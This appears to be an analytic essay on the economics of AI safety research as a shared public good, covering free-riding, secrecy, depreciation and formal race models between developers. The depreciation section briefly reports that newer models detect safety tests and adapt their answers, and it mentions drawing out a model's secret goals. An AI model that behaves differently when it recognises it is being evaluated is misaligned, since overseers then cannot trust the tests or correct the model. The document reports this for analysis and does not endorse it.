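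A count of published papers doesn't measure how much safety research companies keep internal. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen wrote of OpenAI's safety work that "most of the work which is done isn't published", while Leo Gao, a researcher there, thought that most of its research on existential risk was published. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing safety work that dealt mainly with practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. Steven Adler, a former employee, did meet resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. The post suggests that most unpublished work stays unpublished for the mundane reasons that papers take time to write and many small engineering improvements don't seem to merit one.

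Publication also helps others less if they cannot check the result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that in most of machine learning, researchers are expected to disclose more when a claim is more consequential. It finds that the reverse is often true for safety claims about the most advanced models.

Some secrecy has a better justification. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety advances can also make AI systems more capable. Better interpretability, for instance, could improve oversight but also enable riskier applications. They think that developers can share monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms with little of this risk, but that alignment research and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check) are harder to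 separate from capabilities. Governments may then treat safety methods as strategic assets, which gives the owners of a method a reason to exclude others from it. This is one of the main reservations Blomquist and colleagues have about calling AI safety a public good.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing lets defenders prepare, but a competitor also learns something about the laboratory's progress and may make its next research investment sooner. More advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. If Ding is right, the developers with the most advanced systems hold a disproportionate share of the knowledge missing from the public stock.

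### Does the contributor gain privately?

In the basic models, a developer gets nothing from its own contribution that the others don't also get. Much safety work does give the developer a private benefit, because it can make its product better. Trout gives the example of hallucination, where a language model presents invented claims as facts. Unreliable models are hard to sell to banks, so a firm that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Competition should therefore encourage firms to spend money on preventing frequent accidents that put customers off.

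Suppose, as in the static example, that each of three developers gains 2√S from the shared stock S and pays 1 per unit it contributes, but that each also gains 2√x from its own contribution x, perhaps because the work improves its product. The stock then reaches a third of its efficient level, compared with a ninth without this private gain. If one developer has to contribute slightly more than it would choose, the other two together offset only about 28% of the increase, instead of all of it. The private gain doesn't shrink when others add to the stock, so it also limits the reaction behind dynamic free-riding, in which developers contribute less as the stock grows.

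*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes incentives to invest in safety in an AI supply chain. A provider sells access to its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in chatbots to answer customers. When a firm's chatbot makes a mistake, for example by giving unqualified legal advice, the firm bears the cost. The provider can pay for safety training that helps all its customers. Each firm can then add training on its own data, which helps only that firm.

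In Tsoy's solution, each firm adds to the provider's training until its model reaches a target level of safety. If the provider does more, the firm does correspondingly less, as in the static game with a constant cost per unit. Total safety rises only once the provider exceeds the firms' target, and the firms then add nothing.

The firms' target is higher than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer costly accidents takes customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry. If accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, then by Tsoy's formulas three firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) would aim for about 29% more training than is best for total profit, but 9% less than would maximise the combined gains of the firms, the provider and their customers. If the products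 are almost interchangeable (0.9), the firms exceed both levels, by 62% and 5%. However, as more firms enter in the model, each earns less and its own target falls.

The provider has the opposite problem. It bears no accident costs and gains from safety training only through access fees, which it negotiates with each firm separately. These fees capture only part of what the training is worth to the firms, so the provider may invest too little. Suppose the fees capture half of that value, and the training's usefulness to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. The provider then does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. If the firms would top up the training in either case, this shortfall makes safety more expensive but leaves the models equally safe.

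Tsoy's model covers toxicity, bad advice and similar errors, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Trout argues that competition does little to reduce catastrophic risks, because they are rare and uncertain and reducing them rarely wins customers. This gets some support from a survey of machine learning experts, in which about 70% wanted society to give safety research "more" or "much more" priority. When the survey's examples of safety research also included everyday problems such as biased decisions, that share stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more".

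The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two opposing pressures without settling which is stronger. Firms in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs tend to spend too little on safety, as some early airlines did, but a risky product can also damage a firm's reputation. The report found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Tsoy's analysis is theoretical, so it does not fill that gap.

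Private gain can also conflict with sharing, because a developer profits most from a safety method when its rivals don't have it. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites interviews in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage to keep private. Blomquist and colleagues worry that labelling safety research a public good could reduce it, since companies may do less if they have to share their advances while bearing the costs. Companies are therefore likely to keep some of the work they have the strongest private incentive to do hidden, while work on catastrophic risks is easier to share but fewer funders are willing to pay for it.

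### Does it depreciate?

Some methods have lasted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, became known through a 2017 paper, and Trout notes that it and its descendants remain central to the most advanced systems. The basic idea has lasted, but developers have also spent years maintaining and extensively refining it.

Tests lose their usefulness faster. Petri needed rewriting within months because models recognised its scenarios. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a news item on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page.

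Suppose, for illustration, that a training method loses half its value in eight years and a test suite in six months. Their depreciation rates are about 8% and 75% a year. With three developers, a 5% discount rate and square-root benefits, the best steady state under the formula given earlier is 33% of the efficient level for the method and 79% for the tests, compared with 11% for both in the static game. If publication were embargoed for six months, outsiders would lose about 4% of the method's value but half of the test suite's.

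Research topics have shifted quickly too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Work on interpretability and understanding fell from 56% to 33% of these papers, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 18% to under 1%. The paper links the change to the arrival of large language models. These figures are weak evidence of depreciation, since a topic's share of a growing field can shrink while its old results stay true. But much of the new work concerns chat models, and might lose value if developers moved to a different kind of system.

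In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to more practical goals. According to the Future of Life Institute, the team attributed the change to the field's successes and failures and to new opportunities from rapid AI progress. It also credited interpretability with achievements such as drawing out a model's secret goals, even though researchers only partly understood the models. So the team changed what it would work on next, but the earlier findings kept at least part of their value.

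The games treat depreciation as a fixed rate that nobody controls, but AI developers partly cause the depreciation of safety knowledge. A company that trains a new kind of model can make everyone's tests less informative, including those it helped to pay for. Its safety contribution then adds to the stock while its other research reduces it, which a constant d cannot represent.

### Can a contributor take it back?

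In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. A former employee says in *On closed-door AI safety research* that the team had mostly been free to publish. Others can still use its papers, which makes them irreversible contributions. But OpenAI could reassign the computing power and the remaining staff, so the capacity to produce more findings is close to the reversible case. In that case, theory allows the worst steady states, and groups in laboratory experiments ended up far below the stand-alone level.

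Researchers can also leave by choice. *One week in AI safety* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team resigned in early 2026. When a researcher joins another safety team, the field loses less than the employer does, because the researcher's knowledge is still used for safety. The field loses more if the researcher stops working on safety, as in this case, where the team's head planned to write poetry.

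Shared tools lie between these cases. A developer can't recover the money it spent on a test suite, but it can stop maintaining the suite. Others can therefore offset a new contribution by cutting upkeep, but only as fast as the tools lose value. Irreversibility gives contributors little protection when tools age fast. If tools lose 75% of their value a year without upkeep, most of any addition would be gone within a year if everyone stopped paying for it.

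Promises about how to use safety knowledge have also proved reversible. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Meta's framework used to require stopping development when a model reached the critical threshold, but now allows it to continue with mitigations. Some of the companies made their commitments depend on what competitors do.

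### Do contributions simply add up?

The stock S is a sum, so ten small contributions are worth as much as one ten times larger. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) uses the economist Scott Barrett's classification of public goods, in which adding up contributions is only one possibility. Cutting carbon emissions depends on everyone's total effort, deflecting an asteroid takes a single successful effort, and eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least. Wulfsohn places the technical problem of aligning a superintelligent AI in the same class as asteroid defence, and expects that governments would make a substantial attempt to solve it if they were not racing one another. Blomquist and colleagues apply all three types to AI safety, with assessment standards calling for broad collaboration, formal verification for a single breakthrough, and basic monitoring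 for attention to the weakest link.

The type changes the static prediction. Suppose that only the largest contribution counts in the original three-developer example. One developer then contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing, while the efficient level is still 9. Underprovision is as severe as before, but one developer now makes the whole contribution, and each would prefer that another did.

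If only the smallest contribution counts, no developer gains by doing more than the one that does least, and none wants to fall behind while the common level is below 1. Any common level from 0 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium. The highest of these is also efficient, because no developer can benefit from the others' work without matching it. The remaining danger is that each developer does little because it expects the others to do little.

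This changes if one developer gains only half as much from safety as the others. That developer stops at 0.25, and the others have no reason to do more, although the efficient level is about 0.69. Because safety depends on the developer that does least, the others would benefit from making safety easier for it, for instance by sharing their methods, and so can have a selfish reason to publish.

Finding a safety method and using it are probably different types of public good. One laboratory's discovery could be enough for everyone, but the method protects the world only if every developer with dangerous models adopts it. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for overall safety, so the weakest adopters may be far behind. Trout adds that an accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did to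 American nuclear power. Plant owners concluded that they were "hostages of each other" and started to police safety across the industry.

Blomquist and colleagues also caution that if everyone describes safety as a global public good, responsibility may spread so widely that there is less pressure on the few companies and states that do most of the advanced development. There are clear moral arguments for holding those few responsible. The label is more useful for measures that work only if many countries take part.

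### Can developers see the stock and one another's contributions?

Developers can react to the stock of safety knowledge only if they can see it. In Fershtman and Nitzan's game, hidden contributions would work like committed plans, because others could not cut back in response, and the steady-state stock would be higher. But others cannot benefit from a safety method they don't know about. The best case in that game would be a developer that shares its results while others cannot predict how much more it will contribute.

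Papers and tools are visible, but much other AI safety knowledge is not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the addition of companies. Companies usually disclose the results of their risk evaluations but say less about the methods. The gap is larger for AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers of 25 of 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, and developers of 23 provide no data from outside testing.

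Outsiders know even less about whether companies use the safeguards they have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that only OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describe any outside verification of safeguards against misuse, and both make it optional. According to the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, companies have often not deployed safeguards on models they use internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Rivals can hardly reward or punish behaviour they cannot observe, and they cannot be sure that a published commitment still holds.

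*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that monitoring how much computing power a laboratory spends on safety does not make any findings public. Such monitoring could help developers hold one another to a promised effort, but it would not add to what they all know. More disclosure can also mislead observers. In Ding's model, a larger subsidy for safety warnings makes each warning more likely to provoke a rival to speed up, although the rival's belief about the sender's progress doesn't change. An observer who saw the same mix of technical reports as before might wrongly conclude that competition had not changed.

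### How the assumptions change the prediction

The table compares five kinds of safety work with the static game for a pure public good. "Better" means a larger share of the efficient level than that game predicts, and "worse" means a smaller share. The ceiling is the highest share that self-interested developers could sustain, and the range covers all the steady states they might end up in. The entries are inferences from the evidence and models above, and they show only the direction of each difference.

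| Kind of safety work | Use by others | Private gain | Depreciation | Withdrawal | How efforts combine | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published training methods | No change | Better | Lower ceiling | Better | No change | Wider range |
| Shared tests and tools | No change | Slightly better | Higher ceiling | Worse if upkeep stops | No change | Wider range |
| Product safety work kept in-house | Less free-riding, less shared benefit | Better | No change | No change | Worse, because work is duplicated | Narrower range |
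| Exploratory research on catastrophic risks | No change | No change | Lower ceiling if results last | Worse, because staff and computing power can move | Better or worse, depending on whether anyone starts | Narrower range if effort is hidden |
| Safeguards in use at each developer | No change | Better for everyday harms only | Higher ceiling | Worse | Better with mutual trust, worse without it | Worse if others cannot check |

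## What do models of competing AI developers say about safety knowledge?

The contribution games leave out AI developers' most direct competition, the race to build the most advanced systems first. Models of AI races include it, but they mostly treat safety either as each developer's own care or as progress that comes from outside. None of the models described here lets developers choose how much to add to a shared stock of safety knowledge. They do predict how developers change their speed when safety knowledge grows, which affects the value of a contribution.

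### Speed against safety

In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a model in which several firms each choose a level of safety once. A firm that cuts its safety is more likely to win, but an unsafe winner may cause a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. Each cut also encourages rivals to cut theirs. Safety in this model is a property of the winner's system, so no firm can use another firm's safety.

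*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies developers who spend on both safety and performance. It finds that, under many parameter values, subsidizing the less safety-conscious developer does more good, because the more careful one gives up less safety to compete. The paper leaves modeling multiple time periods and the accumulation of technology to later work.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and the risk of disaster once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives goes up. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Adding firms reduces total safety work in this model because they can spend their resources on speed instead,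 whereas adding actors left the total unchanged in the static contribution game with constant costs.

### A race in which safety knowledge accumulates

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a stock of safety knowledge like S in the contribution games. The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers divide their computing power, which doubles every six months, among capability research, safety research and customers.

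The hazard at any moment is

(danger of having the current model + danger of improving it) × e^(−S).

Both dangers grow with capability. When a developer gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, its stock of safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month, or about 1.03 a year. Because the stock never depreciates, a year of this research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Half of this growth in S requires no dedicated computing power, and the other half increases with the square root of the share given to safety.

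In this model, developers who slow down reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer exposed to danger from the AI systems they already have. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and no developer would slow down.

Each developer chooses a constant share of computing power for capability research and keeps its safety share at 5%. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the stakes of all of them. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning. With three developers, a month of delay reduces a developer's expected payoff by about 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds. But if one developer slows down, only its own third of the total hazard falls. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce the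 cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 0.083. Under a common rule that binds all three, no developer's odds get worse and each counts the whole hazard, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
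| Three developers, if speed did not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% in the first row are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would choose to put half their computing power into research. The model contributes the comparison between the first row and the others. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8%.

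If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% as large as the one the common rule brings.

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would increase the danger at all of them. In the model, developers slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Capability research becomes a public good, but free-riding doesn't push it below the level that is best for the group, because the model attaches no private cost to contributing. In practice, developers publish with delays and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish.

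### How much of a safety gain do developers give back?

Gan's result closest to dynamic free-riding concerns the productivity of safety research. In the next table, only the amount of knowledge that a month of safety research produces varies.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Research share that racing developers choose | Risk when they race |
|---|---|---|---|
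| 0.75 × baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 × baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 × baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 × baseline | 32% | 95% | 44% |

If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall by 12 percentage points if developers kept the same speed, but they speed up, and it falls by only 9. In the rows above the baseline, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Developers speed up because the extra knowledge has already removed much of the hazard ahead, so another month of delay removes less of it, while the prize for arriving early is as large as before.

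The top row has received less attention but matters just as much. When the productivity of safety research rises from 0.75 of the baseline to the baseline, developers slow down sharply, and the risk falls by 14 points instead of the 11 that better knowledge alone would bring. When safety research produces very little knowledge, developers gain little by waiting for it, so they race as fast as they can. As research becomes more productive, they at first have more reason to wait, but later that reason disappears. Whether developers offset safety progress or reinforce it therefore depends on how productive safety research already is, which nobody has measured.

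Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every developer must raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk when they race falls from 75% to 53.6%. Developers put the rest of their computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. The model's formulas give a risk of about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50% of computing power, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the reduction. Diminishing returns limit the improvement more, since five times as much computing power for safety makes learning only 62% faster. Gan draws the same lesson for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose audits could increase safety effort but leave developers free to choose their speed.

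Others had already worried that safety knowledge might not always make AI systems safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore this possibility for a breakthrough that teaches everyone how to make AI safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough unless people also consider how to deploy and govern it.

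The offset has a similar effect on a potential contributor to free-riding, although it is a different problem because nobody in Gan's model reduces their safety work when others do more. Developers use part of the risk reduction that the contributor pays for to go faster, which mostly changes which developer wins the prize. A public funder faces the same loss, even if it has no wish to free-ride.

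### When faster safety progress favours restraint

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once one does, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can occur, and the hazard rate stays the same or rises as the leading firm's capability moves further above the threshold.

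Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by a smaller amount, as its rival's capability rises. The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace, which means developing only as fast as the threshold rises. A firm that has fallen behind may race until it catches up, while the leader waits if it is not too far above the threshold.

As an invented example, suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 30% a year and reduces its rival's by 20%, and that the hazard is 5% a year anywhere above the threshold. The percentages are continuous growth rates. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow by an extra (1 − g) × 10% a year. If this exceeds the 5% hazard, both firms prefer racing, and pacing cannot last.

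Suppose a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing to the threshold's pace for a moment, the firm gives up growth of (1 − g) × 30% and avoids the hazard. If the hazard is larger than this loss, the firm does better by slowing down, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. For a hazard between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

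| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing possible if the hazard is at least | Racing possible if the hazard is at most | Equilibria at a 5% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of full speed | 6% | 18% | Racing |
| 60% | 4% | 12% | Racing and pacing |
| 90% | 1% | 3% | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that stays within the threshold gives up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds for all the hazard functions they allow, even though faster progress also makes racing less dangerous. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at full speed, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Firms may also keep racing if capabilities start far above the threshold, because safety would take too long to catch up.

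Pacing also depends on whether the firms can see each other's progress. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, the firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the example with safety progress at 60% of full speed, and with a discount rate of 12%, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival reacts is shorter than about two years.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh describe how firms can free-ride on each other's restraint. Two firms advance until they stop for good, and each would prefer to stop second. If a firm doubts that its rival is rational, quicker detection can make matters worse at first, because the firm loses less by waiting to see whether the rival stops. With fast enough detection, stopping early becomes an equilibrium again.

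Experiments support part of this account. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Under the rules given in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, unsafe development always earns a player more in the current round and builds up a risk only for that player. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond to a shared danger.

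### Why the two models disagree

In Gan's model, above the baseline, better safety research makes developers go faster, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint easier to sustain. The main reason is that safety progress changes the benefit of waiting in Gan's model and what a firm gives up by waiting in Fudenberg and Koh's. Gan assumes that knowledge reduces the hazard by the same proportion at every level of capability and that no level is completely safe, so progress doesn't change how much waiting reduces a developer's chance of the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress raises the threshold below which development is harmless, so a firm that stays below it can develop faster and gives up less by holding back.

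The papers also study different things. Gan calculates the speed and risk in one equilibrium, in which developers choose constant research shares and cannot later adjust them in response to one another. Fudenberg and Koh study which parameter values allow pacing to be an equilibrium between firms that do react to one another.

In both models, faster safety progress can lead firms to develop faster. Firms that pace develop as fast as the threshold rises, so if safety progress accelerates from 60% to 80% of full speed, they develop a third faster. All of the extra safety progress goes into speed, compared with about a third at most in Gan's calculations. The risk still stays at zero because the firms were already safe. Faster safety progress helps earlier, when it makes it possible for firms to move from racing to pacing.

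Which account fits better therefore depends largely on whether safety research can identify a safe level of capability. Fudenberg and Koh's would fit well if tests could reliably show that an AI model is below that threshold. Present methods reduce some risks but don't show that a model is safe. Gan's version seems closer to this situation, since firms can hardly agree to stay below a threshold they cannot identify.

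### Deploying before a rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies the decision to deploy AGI rather than the speed of research. Two players watch the value of the technology fluctuate, and either can deploy first. The probability that the system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything, and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. A player that expects its rival to deploy will also deploy once the technology is worth 2, because half of 2 covers the cost. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this threshold, since the player would suffer it anyway if the rival's system failed. But if each player would lose 10 in a catastrophe, deployment has a positive expected value only when the technology is worth more than 12. Tan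 calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

If safety research raises the chance of success to 80%, players deploy once the value reaches 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile only from 3.75. The range of harmful deployments shrinks from 10 to 2.5. Safety knowledge again makes players a little hastier, as they now deploy at a lower value, but in this example it still does much more good than harm.

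The size of the catastrophe does not matter in Tan's model because Tan assumes that if a developer holds back, a rival will deploy immediately at the same level of safety. Holding back therefore never gains time for research. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, it does gain time, and a greater danger can make developers more careful.

In Tan's main model, safety research proceeds at a fixed rate. Tan also outlines a version in which each player chooses how much to invest in safety, but a player's investment makes only its own system safer. Tan leaves the full treatment of this version to companion work.

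*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model and comes closest to modeling a shared stock of safety knowledge. An intermediary arranges deals in which developers share data or computing power, and it charges a fee on each deal. The fees fund alignment research, which raises the rate of safety learning for every developer. Developers pay because the deals are profitable and the intermediary excludes anyone who bypasses it, so they never decide how much safety research to support.

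Kapelko proves that the suicide region closes in finite time if enough of the research improves safety without speeding up capabilities. But the required level of safety can be very high. If deployment costs 1, the catastrophe costs 100 and the loser still gets a tenth of the market, the chance of failure has to fall to 1 in 800. If the loser gets a hundredth, the chance has to fall to about 1 in 10,000. If the loser gets nothing, the region never closes completely.

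### What would a race with voluntary contributions look like?

Gan's published model has several developers and a stock of safety knowledge, but every developer spends 5% on safety whatever the others do, so none can free-ride. It would be natural to extend the model by letting each developer choose how much to spend on safety. The knowledge would also have to be shared, so that each developer's safety research lowers the hazard at all of them.

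Safety research would also need to take computing power away from something developers value. Gan's developers gain nothing from the computing power they give to customers, and Gan notes that they would move it all into safety if they were free to choose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), includes the value of customer services, but it studies one regulated developer without rivals. It finds that safety research should come early relative to customer services, because early knowledge protects against more of the later hazard. In that model, giving up 11.5% of customer services lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

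A rough calculation with Gan's numbers illustrates the static problem. It assumes that the stock depends on the three developers' average safety share, that each unit of computing power taken from customers costs a fixed amount of revenue, and that each developer would choose a 5% safety share for itself. With capability research held at 50%, the three would do best collectively with a safety share of a little over 30%, which would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. The 5% is Gan's assumption, so the result is not an estimate of actual underspending.

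A model of dynamic free-riding must also let developers adjust their safety spending as the stock grows. In the simpler games, they cut back because each unit of knowledge was worth less than the one before, but that need not be true here. If H is the cumulative hazard, the probability of survival is e^(−H), and a small addition to the stock raises it in proportion to H × e^(−H). The gain is largest when H is 1, where the probability of catastrophe is 63%.

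| Catastrophe probability | Gain in survival per small unit of knowledge |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.23 |
| 75% | 0.35 |
| 63% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 |

When the risk is above 63%, one developer's contribution makes further contributions more valuable, because it raises the chance that anyone will survive to benefit from them. Developers might then encourage one another, as in the projects that pay off only on completion. Below 63%, returns diminish and each developer has a reason to leave the work to others. This calculation assumes that speed is constant and that the cost of safety research doesn't depend on survival. If developers paid with a share of their eventual winnings instead, returns would diminish at every level of risk.

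In the full game, a contributor would have to expect others to contribute less and race faster. These two reactions could interact, since a developer that moves computing power from safety into capability research does both. Gan's stock of safety knowledge keeps its value however much models change. If it instead depreciated with each advance in capability, developers would have another reason to slow down.

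Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms would have a different incentive if they could pay to make the threshold rise faster. In the earlier example, pacing is worth 16.7 times a firm's current yearly profit when safety advances at 60% of full speed, 20 times at 70% and 25 times at 80%. Each step is worth more than the last because safety research limits how fast pacing firms can grow. Racing is worth 14.3 times current yearly profit at all three speeds. Firms that expect to pace would have a commercial reason to fund safety research, while firms that expect to race would have no such reason unless faster progress changed what they expect of each other.

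## Does expecting cheaper safety research later reduce research now?

In the games so far, a unit of safety knowledge cost the same whenever an actor paid for it. AI developers now expect AI systems to do much of the safety research, which could make it far cheaper within a few years. That would be a good reason to do less now, and the waiting would be efficient because a planner acting for everyone would also postpone some of the work. In strategic waiting, an actor postpones additional research because the others will pay for part of it later.

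### A two-period example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers each gain 2√S from the stock S today and 2√S again tomorrow, which could be several years away. Adding a unit to the stock costs 1 today and 0.25 tomorrow. Knowledge does not depreciate, and nobody discounts the future.

Tomorrow's game is the same as the earlier static game, but with a cost of 0.25 instead of 1. A planner buys research until 3/√S = 0.25, which happens at a stock of 144. Self-interested developers stop when 1/√S = 0.25, at a stock of 16.

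A unit bought today brings a benefit today and saves somebody from buying it tomorrow for 0.25. The planner counts the whole saving, so the net cost is 0.75. The efficient stock today therefore satisfies 3/√S = 0.75, which gives S = 16.

If developers commit to their plans in advance, what one buys today doesn't change what the others buy tomorrow. A developer that buys a unit today can therefore buy one fewer tomorrow and keep the full saving. It stops buying today when the stock S reaches 1.78, where 1/√S = 0.75.

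With stock-dependent strategies, the three developers will buy enough tomorrow to bring the stock to 16. If they split that purchase equally, an extra unit bought today reduces each developer's purchase tomorrow by a third of a unit. The developer that bought the extra unit saves only 0.083, and the other two get the rest of the saving. The unit therefore has a net cost of 0.917 to that developer, and setting 1/√S equal to 0.917 gives a stock of 1.19.

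If research still cost 1 tomorrow, nobody would gain by waiting, and the developers would buy all their research today. Comparing this case with the one where research gets cheaper separates the two kinds of waiting.

| Today's stock | If a unit costs 1 tomorrow | If a unit costs 0.25 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 36 | 16 |
| Committed plans | 4 | 1.78 |
| Stock-dependent strategies | 4 | 1.19 |

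The lower price cuts the stock by 56% for both the planner and committed developers. Strategic waiting then cuts today's stock by another third, from 11% of the efficient level to 7.4%.

Tomorrow's stock is 16 with or without strategic waiting, because the developers make up the difference once research is cheap. Waiting also lowers payoffs only slightly, with each developer getting 8.55 over both periods compared with 8.89 under committed plans. The efficient plan would give each developer 16. But these payoffs leave out the possibility that a catastrophe today ends the game, which would make a low stock today matter much more.

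Strategic waiting matters most when later research is only moderately cheaper.

| Cost of a unit tomorrow | Efficient stock today | Committed plans | Stock-dependent strategies | Reduction from strategic waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 2.78 | 1.33 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.78 | 1.19 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 13% |
| 0.03 | 9.6 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 4% |

A developer that buys research early saves the others part of tomorrow's cost. If that cost is close to zero, they save little, and almost all of the waiting is efficient. In this example, however cheap research becomes, today's stock never falls below 1, the amount the developers would buy if the knowledge had no value after today.

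The result also depends on who developers expect to do the later work. If everyone expects one developer to do all of it, perhaps because it has the best AI researchers, that developer keeps the whole saving of 0.25. It then builds a stock of 1.78 on its own today, and strategic waiting disappears. Strategic waiting also has a smaller effect when the later price is uncertain. If research has only a 50% chance of becoming cheap and otherwise still costs 1, waiting reduces today's stock by 17% instead of 33%.

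### What developers plan and what automated researchers have achieved

AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI systems for safety as those systems improve. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe OpenAI's plan to build a human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems, though they think the plan may now be obsolete. They add that DeepMind expects future AI to improve human oversight or even make it unnecessary.

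According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Some people hope self-improving AI systems will find a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear this route. Anthropic writes that once its model Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers, the company might want Claude to align stronger successors directly.

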